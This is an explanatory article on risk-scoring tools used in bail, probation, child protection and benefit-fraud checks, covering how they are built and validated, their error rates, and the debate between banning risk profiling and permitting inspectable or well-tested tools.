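# Predictive tools in public decisions: how far officials should rely on tools they can inspect, and whether to ban them

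## Risk scores in public offices and the choices about them

A predictive tool is a formula or model that turns recorded facts about a person or place into an estimate of a future or hidden event, such as a new arrest, a missed court date or a false benefit claim. Its output for one case is a risk score: a probability, a number of points, or a category such as low, medium or high. The practice is older than machine learning. Kentucky set up its pretrial service in 1976, and in its early years staff already used a point scale to inform decisions about release, as Darcy (2026), in *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview*, recounts. The tool they use today is still a short list of factors. The main uses of such tools are:

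- Bail and sentencing: judges in many American courts see a score before they decide on release before trial, and in some states before they pass sentence.
- Probation: officers use scores to decide how closely to supervise someone, in the Netherlands with a formula known as OxRec.
- Child protection: staff who take calls about suspected abuse use a score to help decide which reports to investigate.
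- Benefit fraud: British officials check requests for advance payments that a model rates as high risk.
- Policing: US Border Patrol units analyse people's finances to find drivers for local police to stop, according to a 404 Media investigation that Techdirt, in its *predictive policing* coverage, relayed in September 2026.

Most of these uses are risk profiling, which means choosing whom to check or restrain by estimating how likely a person or group is to break a law or rule. In June 2026 the human rights organisation Amnesty International (2026) called on states to ban risk profiling in crime control, migration and social security, based on its report *Automating Suspicion*. Others would keep a tool as long as it is inspectable, meaning that a person can read its inputs, formula and weights and use them to trace how a score arose. Still others care less about reading the formula than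 about how well the scores did in tests.

### From past cases to a decision

Developers build a predictive tool from past cases with known outcomes. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used its Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to sort reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. The tool's developers used nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with 800 items of administrative data available when each call came in, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

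Then they choose an outcome to predict. They have to use what the files record, such as arrests, court orders and repeat calls, because no file records "harm" or "crime" directly. The first Allegheny model predicted both a further referral and the child's removal from home. The county later dropped further referrals because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The tool now estimates the probability that a judge will order a removal within two years. The department's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but some children are harmed and never removed. Amnesty International objects in general to substitutes of this kind, such as using re-arrest to measure reoffending or counting an honest mistake on a benefit form as fraud.

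Next comes the arithmetic that links facts to outcome. A common method is logistic regression, which fits an equation of this form to the old cases:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the outcome, each x is a recorded fact (for example, 1 if the person has a prior violent conviction and 0 if not), and each b after b₀ is the weight of the corresponding x. Raising the number e to the power b gives the odds ratio for that fact. A fact with an odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds of the outcome.

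The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a free bail tool, shows how such an equation becomes a score sheet. Its makers analysed 750,000 past cases, Good Morning America reported. They then rounded the odds ratios into points to make scoring easier, according to a researcher whom Stanford Law School (2019) quotes in a fact sheet on the tool. The outcome is a list of nine factors, among them age at arrest, pending charges and past failures to appear in court. In Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* anyone can look up the points. Four factors count towards the score for failing to appear, seven towards the score for a new arrest and five towards a warning flag for violence. (The word "weight" has a second use in this subject. The weight of a score is how far it moves, or should move, an official's judgement in a case.)

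A score has no effect until someone attaches a consequence to it, and the threshold is the score at which that consequence begins. Allegheny scores run from 1 to 20. At 18 or above, if the household includes a child under 16, the software shows the call screener the label "high-risk protocol" instead of a number and makes an investigation the default. At 12 or below, if every child is at least seven, the default is no investigation. Supervisors may override the default. An override is an official's decision to depart from the score or the recommended action. Bail courts use a local table that pairs PSA scores with conditions of release, so the same score can lead to different conditions in different counties.

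A risk tool is of little use unless it has been validated. Validation means testing the tool's accuracy on people whose data were not used to build it, ideally people from the population it will be used on. *What is Validation?*, from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, gives the simplest design, which is to build the formula on a random 500 of 1,000 past defendants and test it on the other 500. An agency that imports a tool from elsewhere has to follow its own cases over time instead, and agencies do not always do this before using the tool. Wisconsin adopted COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, for its corrections staff in 2012. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, writing for the state's supreme court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), noted that judges were by then reading its scores at sentencing, though the state had still not completed a validation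 study on its own population.

### One thousand people

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people on probation will reoffend. A tool scores all 1,000, and staff flag the 250 with the highest scores.

| | Will reoffend | Will not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 160 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 110 | 640 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The numbers are invented, but the tool's AUC (a measure explained below) of about 0.69 is typical of real tools. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, a 2022 review of 36 studies, found AUCs between 0.57 and 0.75 in the larger independent tests.

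The base rate is how common the predicted event is in the whole group, here 20 percent. A false positive is a person whom the tool flags but who would not have done the thing predicted, and the table has 160 of them. The tool wrongly flags 20 percent of the 800 people who would not have done it, and 64 percent of its 250 flags are wrong. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so it helps to know which one a speaker is using to criticize or praise the tool.

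Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a predictive tool when the base rate is low. This tool catches 90 future reoffenders, while staff who picked 250 people by lottery would catch about 50. Yet the tool classifies 730 of the 1,000 people correctly, and a rule that nobody will ever reoffend would get 800 right. The legal article *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* explains why that comparison misleads: predicting that nobody will reoffend violently is wrong only 5 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the group, but it is useless to a court that wants to find the most dangerous people.

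The base rate also affects how often a flag is correct. If only 100 of the 1,000 were going to reoffend, a tool that separated the two groups equally well would, at the same threshold, flag 45 of them and 180 people who would not. Four in five flags would be wrong. An agency that uses a tool on a lower-risk population will therefore get a larger share of wrong flags, even if the formula works as well as before.

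Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, and statistics alone can't determine which balance is right. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, flagging only the top 100 people would catch about 45 reoffenders and produce 55 false positives. Flagging 500 would catch about 144 reoffenders and miss 56, with 356 false positives.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarises how well a tool ranks people across all possible thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than random, and 1 is perfect. The example contains 160,000 pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender, and a tool with an AUC of 0.69 puts about 110,000 of them in the right order.

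An official who reads "36 percent" needs the tool to be calibrated, meaning that its predicted rates match the observed rates. Of people scored at 20 percent, for example, about 20 in 100 should do the thing predicted. AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on how the tool ranks people. If a well-calibrated tool's probabilities were all halved, the ranking would stay the same, but the numbers the official sees would be wrong. *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide*, a 2014 test of a well-known instrument for violent offenders, found a respectable AUC of 0.72 but poor calibration. In the tool's nine risk bands, the observed rates of violence differed substantially from those its developers had published.

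### Who can see what

Disclosure means making facts about a tool available, but the term is too vague to use in an argument unless it specifies who receives those facts. A public body can disclose them to the public, the official who uses the tool, the person it scores, or an auditor who checks it, and it can disclose them to some of these and not others.

COMPAS is the standard example of a secret tool. A comparison by the R Street Institute (2023), an American think tank, lists all of the PSA's factors but can give only broad categories for COMPAS, such as criminal history, family and employment. Its developer treats the weights as a trade secret, so neither Eric Loomis nor the Wisconsin judge who sentenced him after reading his COMPAS report could see them. Loomis did see his scores and 21 questions with his recorded answers, including a count of 12 previous arrests, and he could dispute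 any of the answers. Justice Bradley gave this as one reason for rejecting his claim that the secrecy had denied him due process.

Auditors had been testing COMPAS for years. In 2012, New York's criminal justice agency examined the tool's reoffending scale and judged its accuracy satisfactory. Such a test requires scores and outcomes for many people but not the formula, which is a large part of why some people put testing ahead of inspection.

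The British benefit model is closed in a different way. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record from December 2025, describes the model's purpose and claims that it finds fraud risk about three times as effectively as a random sample. The department withholds the architecture, the training data and the scale of use, citing the law-enforcement exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. Campaigners with internal documents put the scale at almost a million claims a year in Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. One auditor, the Independent Monitoring Authority (2026), which watches over the rights of European citizens in Britain, has had somewhat more access and discussed the details of the model's fairness assessment with the department.

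The department does not give the officials who decide on flagged requests a risk rating or tell them that the model selected the case. It also mixes in randomly chosen requests so that they cannot guess. It does this to guard against human bias, and the design makes sense as a defence against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Caseworkers may stop looking for innocent explanations when they see "high risk", or stop looking for problems when they see no flag.

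Officials can rely too heavily on a score, which is automation bias, but they can also ignore one that deserved attention. The aim is warranted reliance, which means following a score when it is likely to be right and departing from it when it is likely to be wrong. Warranted reliance is hard to detect. In the example above, 64 percent of flags are wrong, so an official who overrode flags at random would be right in 64 percent of those overrides. Only a higher success rate would be evidence of judgement.

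Hiding the score, however, can leave officials unaware that a model picked the case, so they cannot explain this to the claimant or notice when the model starts to pick strange cases. Allegheny County compromises by showing the score or the protocol label to call screeners but never to the investigators who visit the family. But the screeners do not necessarily understand the score they see. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that researchers who interviewed the screeners in 2022 found that they did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, and that some reran it with slightly altered details to work out its logic. By then, the county had published a good deal about the tool, and outside academics had evaluated it.

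### From a ban to an automatic decision

The strictest policy is a ban. Amnesty International wants one that applies "even when humans make the final decisions" and that covers rules-based systems as well as those learned from data, so it would ban even a points list on paper. It wants authorities to stop using these systems even before such laws exist. Its list of fields does not mention child protection, although its wider phrase, "high stakes contexts", might cover it.

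A more permissive policy lets the official treat the score as one factor among several. The Wisconsin Supreme Court chose this policy in the Loomis case. A judge may consider a COMPAS score, but the law limits how much weight it can have, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The trial judge had said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score. The supreme court accepted this, but it is unclear what purpose the score then served.

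Under a presumption, the score sets the default and the official may override it. Allegheny County uses this arrangement, and its default is fairly weak. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff accepted 61 percent of the automatic flags for investigation, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Defaults still have some influence, because overriding one takes effort. Some screeners told interviewers that they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required.

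At the far end, the score determines the decision, and Kentucky comes close to that. Since January 2017 its pretrial staff have had to release low- and moderate-risk people who face non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanour charges without asking a judge, Darcy explains, and the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* page adds certain lesser felonies. Everyone else goes before a judge, so people can be released automatically but not detained automatically. The British model works similarly. The department insists that the model makes no automated decisions, and an official does decide flagged requests, but according to the same record the department approves some other requests automatically. Automatic leniency spares many people a delay, but it also means that no official reviews the cases it gets wrong, which are people like the 110 reoffenders in the "Not flagged" row of the table.

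### What the choice turns on

Some of the disagreement is about facts, including how well a tool predicts outcomes for the people it will actually score and how well officials do without it. Before Allegheny had its tool, screeners sent almost half of the lowest-risk cases for investigation and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones, though those risk levels come from the tool's own ranking. It also matters whether officials who see a score depart from it in the right cases, whether being able to read the formula helps them do so, whether publication leads anyone to find and correct errors, and what officials fall back on once a tool is gone.

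The remaining questions are about values. In the example, the agency wrongly flags 160 people to find 90. Many people would accept those errors if a flag delayed an advance by a day, which is the median delay the British department reports, but far fewer would if it counted towards a prison term. Other questions are whether the state owes people an account of how it scored them, however accurate the score, and whether it may restrain a person because others with a similar record went on to offend.

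Amnesty International argues that the data needed to predict crime or fraud well "does not and will never exist", and that risk profiling violates the right to equality. A tool that passed a hard test would be evidence against the first claim but would do little to weaken the second. Someone who believes that the state may not turn people into suspects because of other people's records has no reason to accept such a tool, however high its AUC.

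## The case for banning risk profiling by the state

Amnesty International's case for banning risk profiling rests on a rule of human rights law. A state discriminates if it treats people differently on grounds such as ethnicity, sex or disability without a reasonable and objective justification. The rule also covers criteria that look neutral but mainly affect one group. After reviewing 133 peer-reviewed publications and its own case studies, the organisation concludes that risk profiling always produces such differences in treatment, and that no state can justify them in crime control, migration or social security.

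### Proxies and old discrimination

Tools for predicting crime rely on proxies for crime, such as arrests. An arrest depends both on what a person did and on where police were looking. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely and arrests there go up, the figures alone cannot show whether crime went up too. Fraud is even harder to record, because it requires intent. Amnesty International compares it with credit card fraud, where a bank can check a payment against the customer's habits and then ask the customer whether it was genuine. A benefits office cannot check so quickly, and proving that a false statement was deliberate can take years. In 2013 the Dutch tax authority avoided this problem by building a model from past applications, some correct and some incorrect. The model gave higher fraud scores to people whose forms resembled the incorrect ones and to people without Dutch nationality.

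This objection is strong against a tool that claims to predict fraud or crime, but weaker against one that predicts what the files do record. Courts record whether defendants turned up, and a benefits office that only wants to correct wrong payments can use past errors as its target without claiming that they were fraud. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions for deciding whether a predictive task is legitimate, and some tasks could presumably pass.

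The records also reflect earlier discrimination. If landlords, employers and police have treated a minority badly for decades, its members will on average have worse housing, less stable work and more arrests. Deleting ethnicity from the data does little, because it can still be inferred from these other facts together. Danish benefits officials told Amnesty International in January 2024 that they would regard an address with "far too many residents" for its size as a sign of fraud. Migrant families in Denmark more often have several generations living together, so a rule about household size affects them more.

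Developers can try to correct for this, for instance by forcing a tool to flag equal shares of two groups. Amsterdam tried harder than most, spending hundreds of thousands of euros over five years on a fraud model, auditing it for bias and consulting welfare recipients about its design. In a live pilot the model still produced biased results and did no better than the caseworkers the city wanted it to replace, and officials ended the project. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2026) judges the movement for fair algorithms "only minimally effective" at preventing harm, but lists a few repairs. For example, British police changed their Harm Assessment Risk Tool because of concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods.

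Technical fixes have not worked well so far. But the discrimination in the data came from decisions people made, and officials will keep making such decisions if the state bans the tool. Although biased data are a reason to distrust a score, they do not show that a ban would leave minorities better off.

### Good predictions and bad policies

Amnesty International argues that even if a tool predicted well, the state would still have to show that acting on the predictions reduces crime or fraud, and a higher number of arrests or detected errors does not show that. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) explain that an accurate prediction can still lead to an ineffective intervention. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out and offer extra teaching, which is little use if the student is moving to another city. A judge who sets high bail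 because of a high risk score may even make the defendant more likely to reoffend.

Defenders of prediction reply that some decisions need only a forecast. Their standard example is carrying an umbrella, which does not affect the rain, so you only need to know whether rain is coming. Wang and colleagues answer that they have found no real decision of this kind, but they looked only at tools that predict future events. A fraud check on a claim already made is much closer to the umbrella example, because the check cannot change whether the claim was false.

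Amnesty International goes too far when it adds that a simple correlation "says nothing meaningful" about how likely someone is to break a rule. A correlation can help predict something without revealing its cause, as a falling barometer helps sailors predict storms. But an agency cannot learn from a correlation how to prevent the offence, or when the pattern is about to stop holding.

### Suspects by resemblance

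Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud risk, using 315 inputs such as age, gender, language skills and neighbourhood. Each year it investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers. Parents, women, young people and people with roommates tended to score higher, though none of those facts is evidence that a particular person cheated. Amnesty International argues that this punishes people for belonging to a statistical group, which it considers wrong even when the averages are accurate. It cites the legal scholar Sonja Starr, who points out that the US Supreme Court has refused to accept group averages as a defence of race or sex discrimination, because the state must treat people as individuals.

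Narayanan separates this objection from the one about racial disparity. Even if COMPAS made errors at the same rate for Black and white defendants, people could still object to locking someone up for a crime that has not happened, on the ground that the state owes everyone the respect due to a responsible agent. Narayanan takes no side in that debate.

Still, the objection cannot condemn every generalisation. Many American states refuse driving licences to all 15-year-olds, including the careful ones, and Starr accepts that government could hardly function without such rules. The objection is strongest when the inputs are traits such as sex and the flag has serious consequences. It applies less clearly to the PSA, the bail tool with nine published factors, because most of those factors concern the defendant's own record, such as past failures to appear in court. The points still come from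 how other defendants behaved, but a judge who counts missed court dates is at least responding to something this defendant did.

Amnesty International does allow automated checks based on facts about the individual. If the income on a tax return differs from the figure the employer reported, the tax office may correct the return or ask for documents, and Amnesty does not count this as profiling. Another of its examples is harder to classify. Amnesty says that selecting people with duplicate benefit claims for fraud checks uses too broad a profile, because probably very few of them are guilty. Yet a duplicate claim is a fact about an individual, just as an income mismatch is, and a mismatch can also result from an honest mistake by the taxpayer or an error by the employer.

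The examples are consistent if the state may use such a fact to correct a payment but not to infer fraud. That rule would be sensible and would permit many automated checks. But no file records intent, so an office has to infer fraud at some point, and the rule leaves open when it may begin to suspect it.

### Checks that confirm the flag

Risk profiling can have what Amnesty International calls a performative effect, meaning that the profile turns hypothetical suspects into recorded ones. Suppose that two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 benefit claimants, and that 5 percent of the claims in each are wrong. An office has time for 200 checks, and a risk profile sends 160 of them to group A and 40 to group B. Staff will find about eight wrong claims in A and two in B. The office's files will then contain four times as many offenders from A, although the error rate is the same in both groups,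 and a model trained on those files may send even more checks to A.

The loop can start if the office counts total findings instead of findings per check. Eight findings in 160 checks and two in 40 are both 5 percent, so an office that compared these rates would see no difference between the groups. It could also check some claims at random and train its model only on those. Police have a harder problem with arrests because they have no list of the offences they missed, so they can't calculate arrests per offence.

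Amnesty International accepts that random samples deal with the bias from uneven checking, though it doubts that truly random samples are common. It objects that they still leave the inequalities in society untouched. That is true, but it is a separate objection from the one about uneven checking. The argument from feedback is much weaker against an agency that keeps a proper random sample and learns from it.

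### What the ban would cover

Amnesty International includes rule-based systems in the ban it proposes, even though it concedes that they are easier to audit. It argues that prejudice can shape a rule as well as a dataset, and that a neutral-looking checklist can hide that prejudice. It also worries that developers can escape a law that covers only AI by converting a neural network into an equivalent set of rules.

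Human review does not prevent the unequal treatment either, because it occurs when the profile selects one person for scrutiny and not another, before an official opens the file. Even a claimant the official clears has gone through an investigation that others escaped. Amnesty International adds that automation bias or a lack of time may keep officials from questioning the score, but its argument would hold even if every official were careful.

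Allowing people to inspect a tool does not remove this kind of wrong. A claimant who can read every weight in the formula learns how the state singled them out, but the state has still done so. Amnesty International does list transparency as one of its safeguards for profiling in other fields, where it does not call for a ban.

The same reasoning can also condemn an official's own suspicion. Amnesty International's definition of risk profiling includes "undocumented assessment by individual officials", such as police on the street or at a border, and the organisation sees the same human rights problems with or without a computer. But the ban it proposes covers only systems. A caseworker who opens a file because a household seems odd is doing much the same thing as the Danish model, and leaves no formula for anyone to challenge. Bail is a harder case, because judges with the power to detain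 dangerous defendants have to estimate danger somehow. A consistent opponent of profiling would therefore have to oppose that power as well as the score that informs it.

Amnesty International also asks states, in its press release *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders*, to stop the development, production and sale of these systems. Other campaigners ask for something narrower. Open Rights Group's British campaign, *End Pre-Crime*, covers policing and criminal justice but not benefit fraud models. The group wants a ban on "crime-predicting" police technology and encourages supporters to lobby their local councillors for one. For police technology that amplifies "systemic oppression" more generally, it asks for a moratorium, with transparency and scrutiny. Fair Trials, which campaigns on criminal justice, has also called for a ban on predictive and profiling systems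 in policing and the courts.

### Random selection

If an agency may not profile, it needs another way to choose whom to check. Amnesty International suggests random selection, which gives everyone the same chance of being checked. It cites a Dutch state committee on discrimination and racism, which in May 2026 called on authorities to replace data-driven profiling with alternatives of this kind. A 2010 World Bank report had already documented random fraud checks in the social security programmes of several countries.

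Dutch student grants give an idea of the price. The agency that pays them, DUO, used a profile based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' home to decide whom to check for wrongful claims. According to the education ministry's figures, checks based on the profile found wrongful claims in 28 to 39 percent of cases, against 3.6 to 3.8 percent in a random sample. For every 1,000 checks, that works out as follows:

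| Method of selection | Wrongful claims found | Students checked without cause |
|---|---|---|
| Risk profile | 280 to 390 | 610 to 720 |
| Random | 36 to 38 | 962 to 964 |

Amnesty International calls the profile a severe operational failure because it was wrong more than six times out of ten, but random selection was worse, at more than nine times out of ten. A profile unrelated to fraud will find it only at the base rate, however low that is, so the organisation is also wrong to argue that almost any targeted selection is guaranteed to beat a random one when an offence is very rare. Rotterdam's own evaluation found its model only marginally better than picking people at random.

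Random selection changes who bears the errors, because inspectors would visit innocent students of every background at the same rate. The ministry eventually concluded that the student profile was discriminatory. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that tests such systems, found no statistical support for using age or type of education. Distance from the parents' home did help to predict wrongful claims, but it was closely tied to migration background. Amnesty International holds that a state must accept higher costs if equal treatment requires them. Many people might accept finding roughly a tenth as many wrongful claims per check for a student grant, but they might not accept this where each missed case does serious harm.

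A lottery is also unsuitable for some decisions. In a bail court, it would jail one defendant and release another with the same record. Wang and colleagues favour partial lotteries for college places and research grants, with an equal chance for everyone who meets a minimum standard. They doubt that these suit bail, where equal treatment has a stricter meaning. A court that gave up risk scores would need some other rule, such as releasing everyone who faces certain charges.

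### From a bad record to "inherently discriminatory"

Amnesty International concludes that risk profiling is inherently discriminatory, but its case studies alone cannot establish that. Journalists and campaigners tend to investigate systems that already look suspicious, so bad systems are overrepresented in their findings, much as people from closely watched neighbourhoods are overrepresented in police records. Amnesty did look for publications with more positive findings, and it knows of no public evaluation of a welfare fraud system that reports high predictive performance. But it also notes that public evaluations are rare, so people outside government know little about the systems without one.

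Amnesty International's better argument does not depend on the cases. All data about people reflect unequal lives, so any profile built on such data will almost unavoidably flag some groups more often than others. But under the legal test that Amnesty itself applies, a difference in treatment is discrimination only if the state cannot justify it. The justification depends on how well the tool works and what it does to the people it flags, which vary from tool to tool. Amnesty tries to show that no profile can be justified by arguing that every profile catches some innocent people and misses some guilty ones, but random checks do this too.

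When a difference in treatment follows ethnic lines, courts demand "very weighty reasons" for it, a test that the organisation describes as "strict in theory, fatal in practice". This supports the claim that profiling is nearly always unlawful when its burden falls on ethnic minorities, but not the claim that it is "inherently" unlawful. A legislature could still reasonably choose a flat ban if it doubted that agencies and courts would identify the rare exceptions correctly.

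### A presumption against prediction

Wang and colleagues reach a conclusion that sounds similar but would work differently in practice. They argue against predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict an individual's future and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely, including COMPAS and Allegheny County's child welfare tool.

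Wang and colleagues tested seven objections against each of the eight cases. Amnesty International also raises some of these, such as the use of proxies and the gap between prediction and policy. Others are more practical. For example, agencies use tools on populations that differ from the training data, and people learn to game the inputs. A proper appeals process also costs enough to cancel the savings that made the tool attractive. The researchers found some evidence for every objection in every case, although much of it was partial or circumstantial.

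They illustrate the problem with a fictional state that drops its minimum driving age and licenses anyone who passes a driving test and has a low predicted risk of an accident. Accidents fall at first, but wealth and neighbourhood turn out to strongly predict them. Families cannot plan because they do not know when a teenager will qualify. Teenagers who are refused a licence cannot find out why, so they cannot appeal effectively. An age limit is unfair to careful 15-year-olds, but everybody knows when they will reach it.

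In their summary, Wang and colleagues conclude that such tools are "illegitimate by default" unless the developer can justify how a tool avoids the flaws. In the version published in 2024, they argue instead that the flaws cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms". Presuming the tools illegitimate would shift the burden of proof from campaigners, who now have to show that a tool does harm, usually after an agency has started to use it. The developer and the agency would have to answer the objections first, with the help of a list of 27 questions, and they could in principle succeed. Wang and colleagues also accept that a flawed tool might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, either kept the flaws or did other serious harm.

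The two also differ in scope. Amnesty International objects to hand-written rules, forecasts about places and the detection of past fraud when the state uses them for risk profiling, but all three fall outside predictive optimization. Wang and colleagues include child protection, which is not on Amnesty's list of fields, and private decisions such as hiring and lending.

Wang and colleagues also suggest replacing complex models with simple ones that people can interpret, so that someone with a bad score has a real chance to contest it. An agency with a short, readable points list and good evidence that acting on the scores helps might therefore satisfy them, but it would not satisfy Amnesty International.

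## The case for permitted use: inspection first or testing first

Wang and colleagues would let an agency use a predictive tool if the agency could answer their objections. Among other opponents of a general ban, some want agencies to show first that people can read the tool, while others want evidence that it works and that officials use it well, and care less whether anyone can follow its arithmetic. The same dispute exists in medicine, where Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* compares models that are interpretable by design with "reliabilism", the position that doctors may trust an opaque model if it proves reliable.

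### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that agencies should use models people can read directly, instead of black boxes with explanations attached. A black box here is a model that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. COMPAS is secret, but according to Rudin, its documentation suggests that people could understand the formula if the company published it.

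The usual way to explain a complicated model is to build a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin's main objection is that the copy can't match the original in every case. If it did, the agency could discard the original and use the copy. A copy that matches in 90 percent of cases gives a wrong explanation in the other 10 percent.

Even a copy that makes the same predictions can give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a model uses only age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in American data, so a copy could reproduce many of the predictions by predicting that Black people will be arrested, although the original never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016, when it fitted a model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

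A second model can also introduce bugs. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), which is fairly positive about explanations, reports a bug in its own work that was caught during development. The obvious way to read the output of LIME, a method for explaining single predictions, reversed every explanation. An agency that missed such a bug would tell people that a fact had raised their score when it had lowered it.

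Rudin's alternative is to have a computer search for the best short model. An algorithm called CORELS looks for the list of rules that makes this sum as small as possible:

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If it is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County in Florida, CORELS found the best list in under a minute. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

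Another algorithm produces a five-line points sheet that uses age and prior arrests to predict arrest within three years of release. One point means a risk of 50 percent, and each further point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Someone released at 22 with three prior arrests, none of them for breaking a local ordinance, scores two points, or 73 percent. Someone released at 30 with the same record scores one point. Anyone can see how much youth counts and object to it. Rudin warns that rounding the results of a regression, as the PSA's makers did, tends not to produce accurate models.

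Rudin proposes a law that would ban deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Rudin expects companies to resist, because they would find it hard to charge for a rule short enough to fit on an index card.

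### Searching a formula for discrimination

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) starts from the difficulty of proving that a person has discriminated. An employer or judge may lie about their reasons or not know them. An investigator can't rerun a judge's decision with only the defendant's race changed, but can change one recorded fact in a formula's input and compare the two scores.

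The investigator can also look at how the developers built the tool. Kleinberg and colleagues separate the program that gives each person a score from the program that learns the scoring rule from past cases. People choose the learning program's cases, inputs and outcome, and bias enters through those choices. If a police department ranks job applicants by how many arrests they are likely to make, for example, it will favour people who would make many arrests over people who would be better at gaining a neighbourhood's trust. An auditor with the data can repeat the training with a different outcome and see how much of a gap between groups disappears. If the auditor repeats it with the same outcome and gets a clearly more accurate tool, the developer was careless or tampered with the result.

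Kleinberg and colleagues propose a different kind of inspection from Rudin's. They argue that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code, so investigators have to run it. They would accept a model too complicated for anyone to read if investigators could examine the data and experiment with the programs. They say the benefit depends on new rules requiring agencies to store every component, including the training data. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. An agency that constantly retrains its tool, for example, may keep no copy of the version that scored a particular person.

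*Demand Limits on Police AI*, a 2026 petition from the British human rights organisation Liberty, applies the demand for inspection to policing. Its slogan is "If you can't audit it, you can't use it", and it would require every police system to produce a traceable record of how it reached a decision. Officers would have to learn how a system works, what its limits are and what their legal responsibilities are. Police would have to notify anyone affected by an AI-assisted decision and give them enough information to challenge it.

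Liberty also wants independent tests before deployment, continuous monitoring afterwards, and a ban on systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory. Its audit rule is less demanding than Rudin's, because a log of inputs, software version and score would let an auditor retrace a decision even if no officer could read the model. But the petition already calls predictive policing algorithms "discriminatory". If the independent regulator that Liberty wants agreed, Liberty's conditions would lead to a ban on them.

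### Results before readability

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Krishnan doubts that there is a general black box problem to solve. One reason is that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical feature makes an algorithm interpretable. Rudin agrees that there can be no all-purpose definition, but suggests that, for tables of recorded facts, a practical measure is how few items a person has to keep in mind.

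Krishnan also argues that people want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, and can often get that in other ways. An agency that wants to know whether a tool treats two groups differently can compare its results for both. If the agency insists on reading the formula, it confuses one means with the goal. An account of how a model produced its output also does not necessarily justify the output. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of the paper, relays Krishnan's comparison with a person who is asked why they gave an answer and responds by describing how their neurons are firing. Krishnan does not go so far as to say that people should abandon the concept of interpretability.

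In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2019) examine how much American law requires officials to reveal. They distinguish fishbowl transparency, which lets the public see what the government holds and does, from reasoned transparency, which requires the government to explain why it acted. Neither requires full disclosure. An agency that uses a model to choose which facilities to inspect could probably keep the model's workings secret under the law-enforcement exemption, and a contractor can claim trade-secret protection.

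Where the government does owe reasons, Coglianese and Lehr think it can give them without making a complex model intuitive. It would reveal the outcome the model predicts and the objective function, which is the quantity, such as Rudin's sum, that training maximizes or minimizes. When officials decide an individual's case, due process also requires information about the model's accuracy. Their claim is about what is lawful, and they decline to say how much disclosure would be good policy. It is therefore compatible with Rudin's mandate, since a legislature can require more than the courts do.

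### Proof that oversight works

Testing only the tool leaves out the official who uses it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance papers and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 require human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. An agency can satisfy the first kind by having someone approve the output without checking it. The other two depend on officials being able to tell a bad score from a good one, and Green finds that most research suggests they can't.

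It is also odd for an agency to adopt a tool because it predicts better than the staff do and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. That claim is too strong for officials who have information the tool lacks, and Green cites an evaluation in which Allegheny County's screeners overrode many of their tool's errors. But an agency can't assume that its own staff will do the same.

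Green also complains that oversight rules protect the wrong people. Austria's public employment service praises the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but when criticized, it calls the algorithm a "second opinion". Managers can take credit for the tool and blame the staff member who accepted its advice. Green sees a similar evasion in the Loomis ruling, because a score cannot improve sentencing if judges are not allowed to let it change a sentence.

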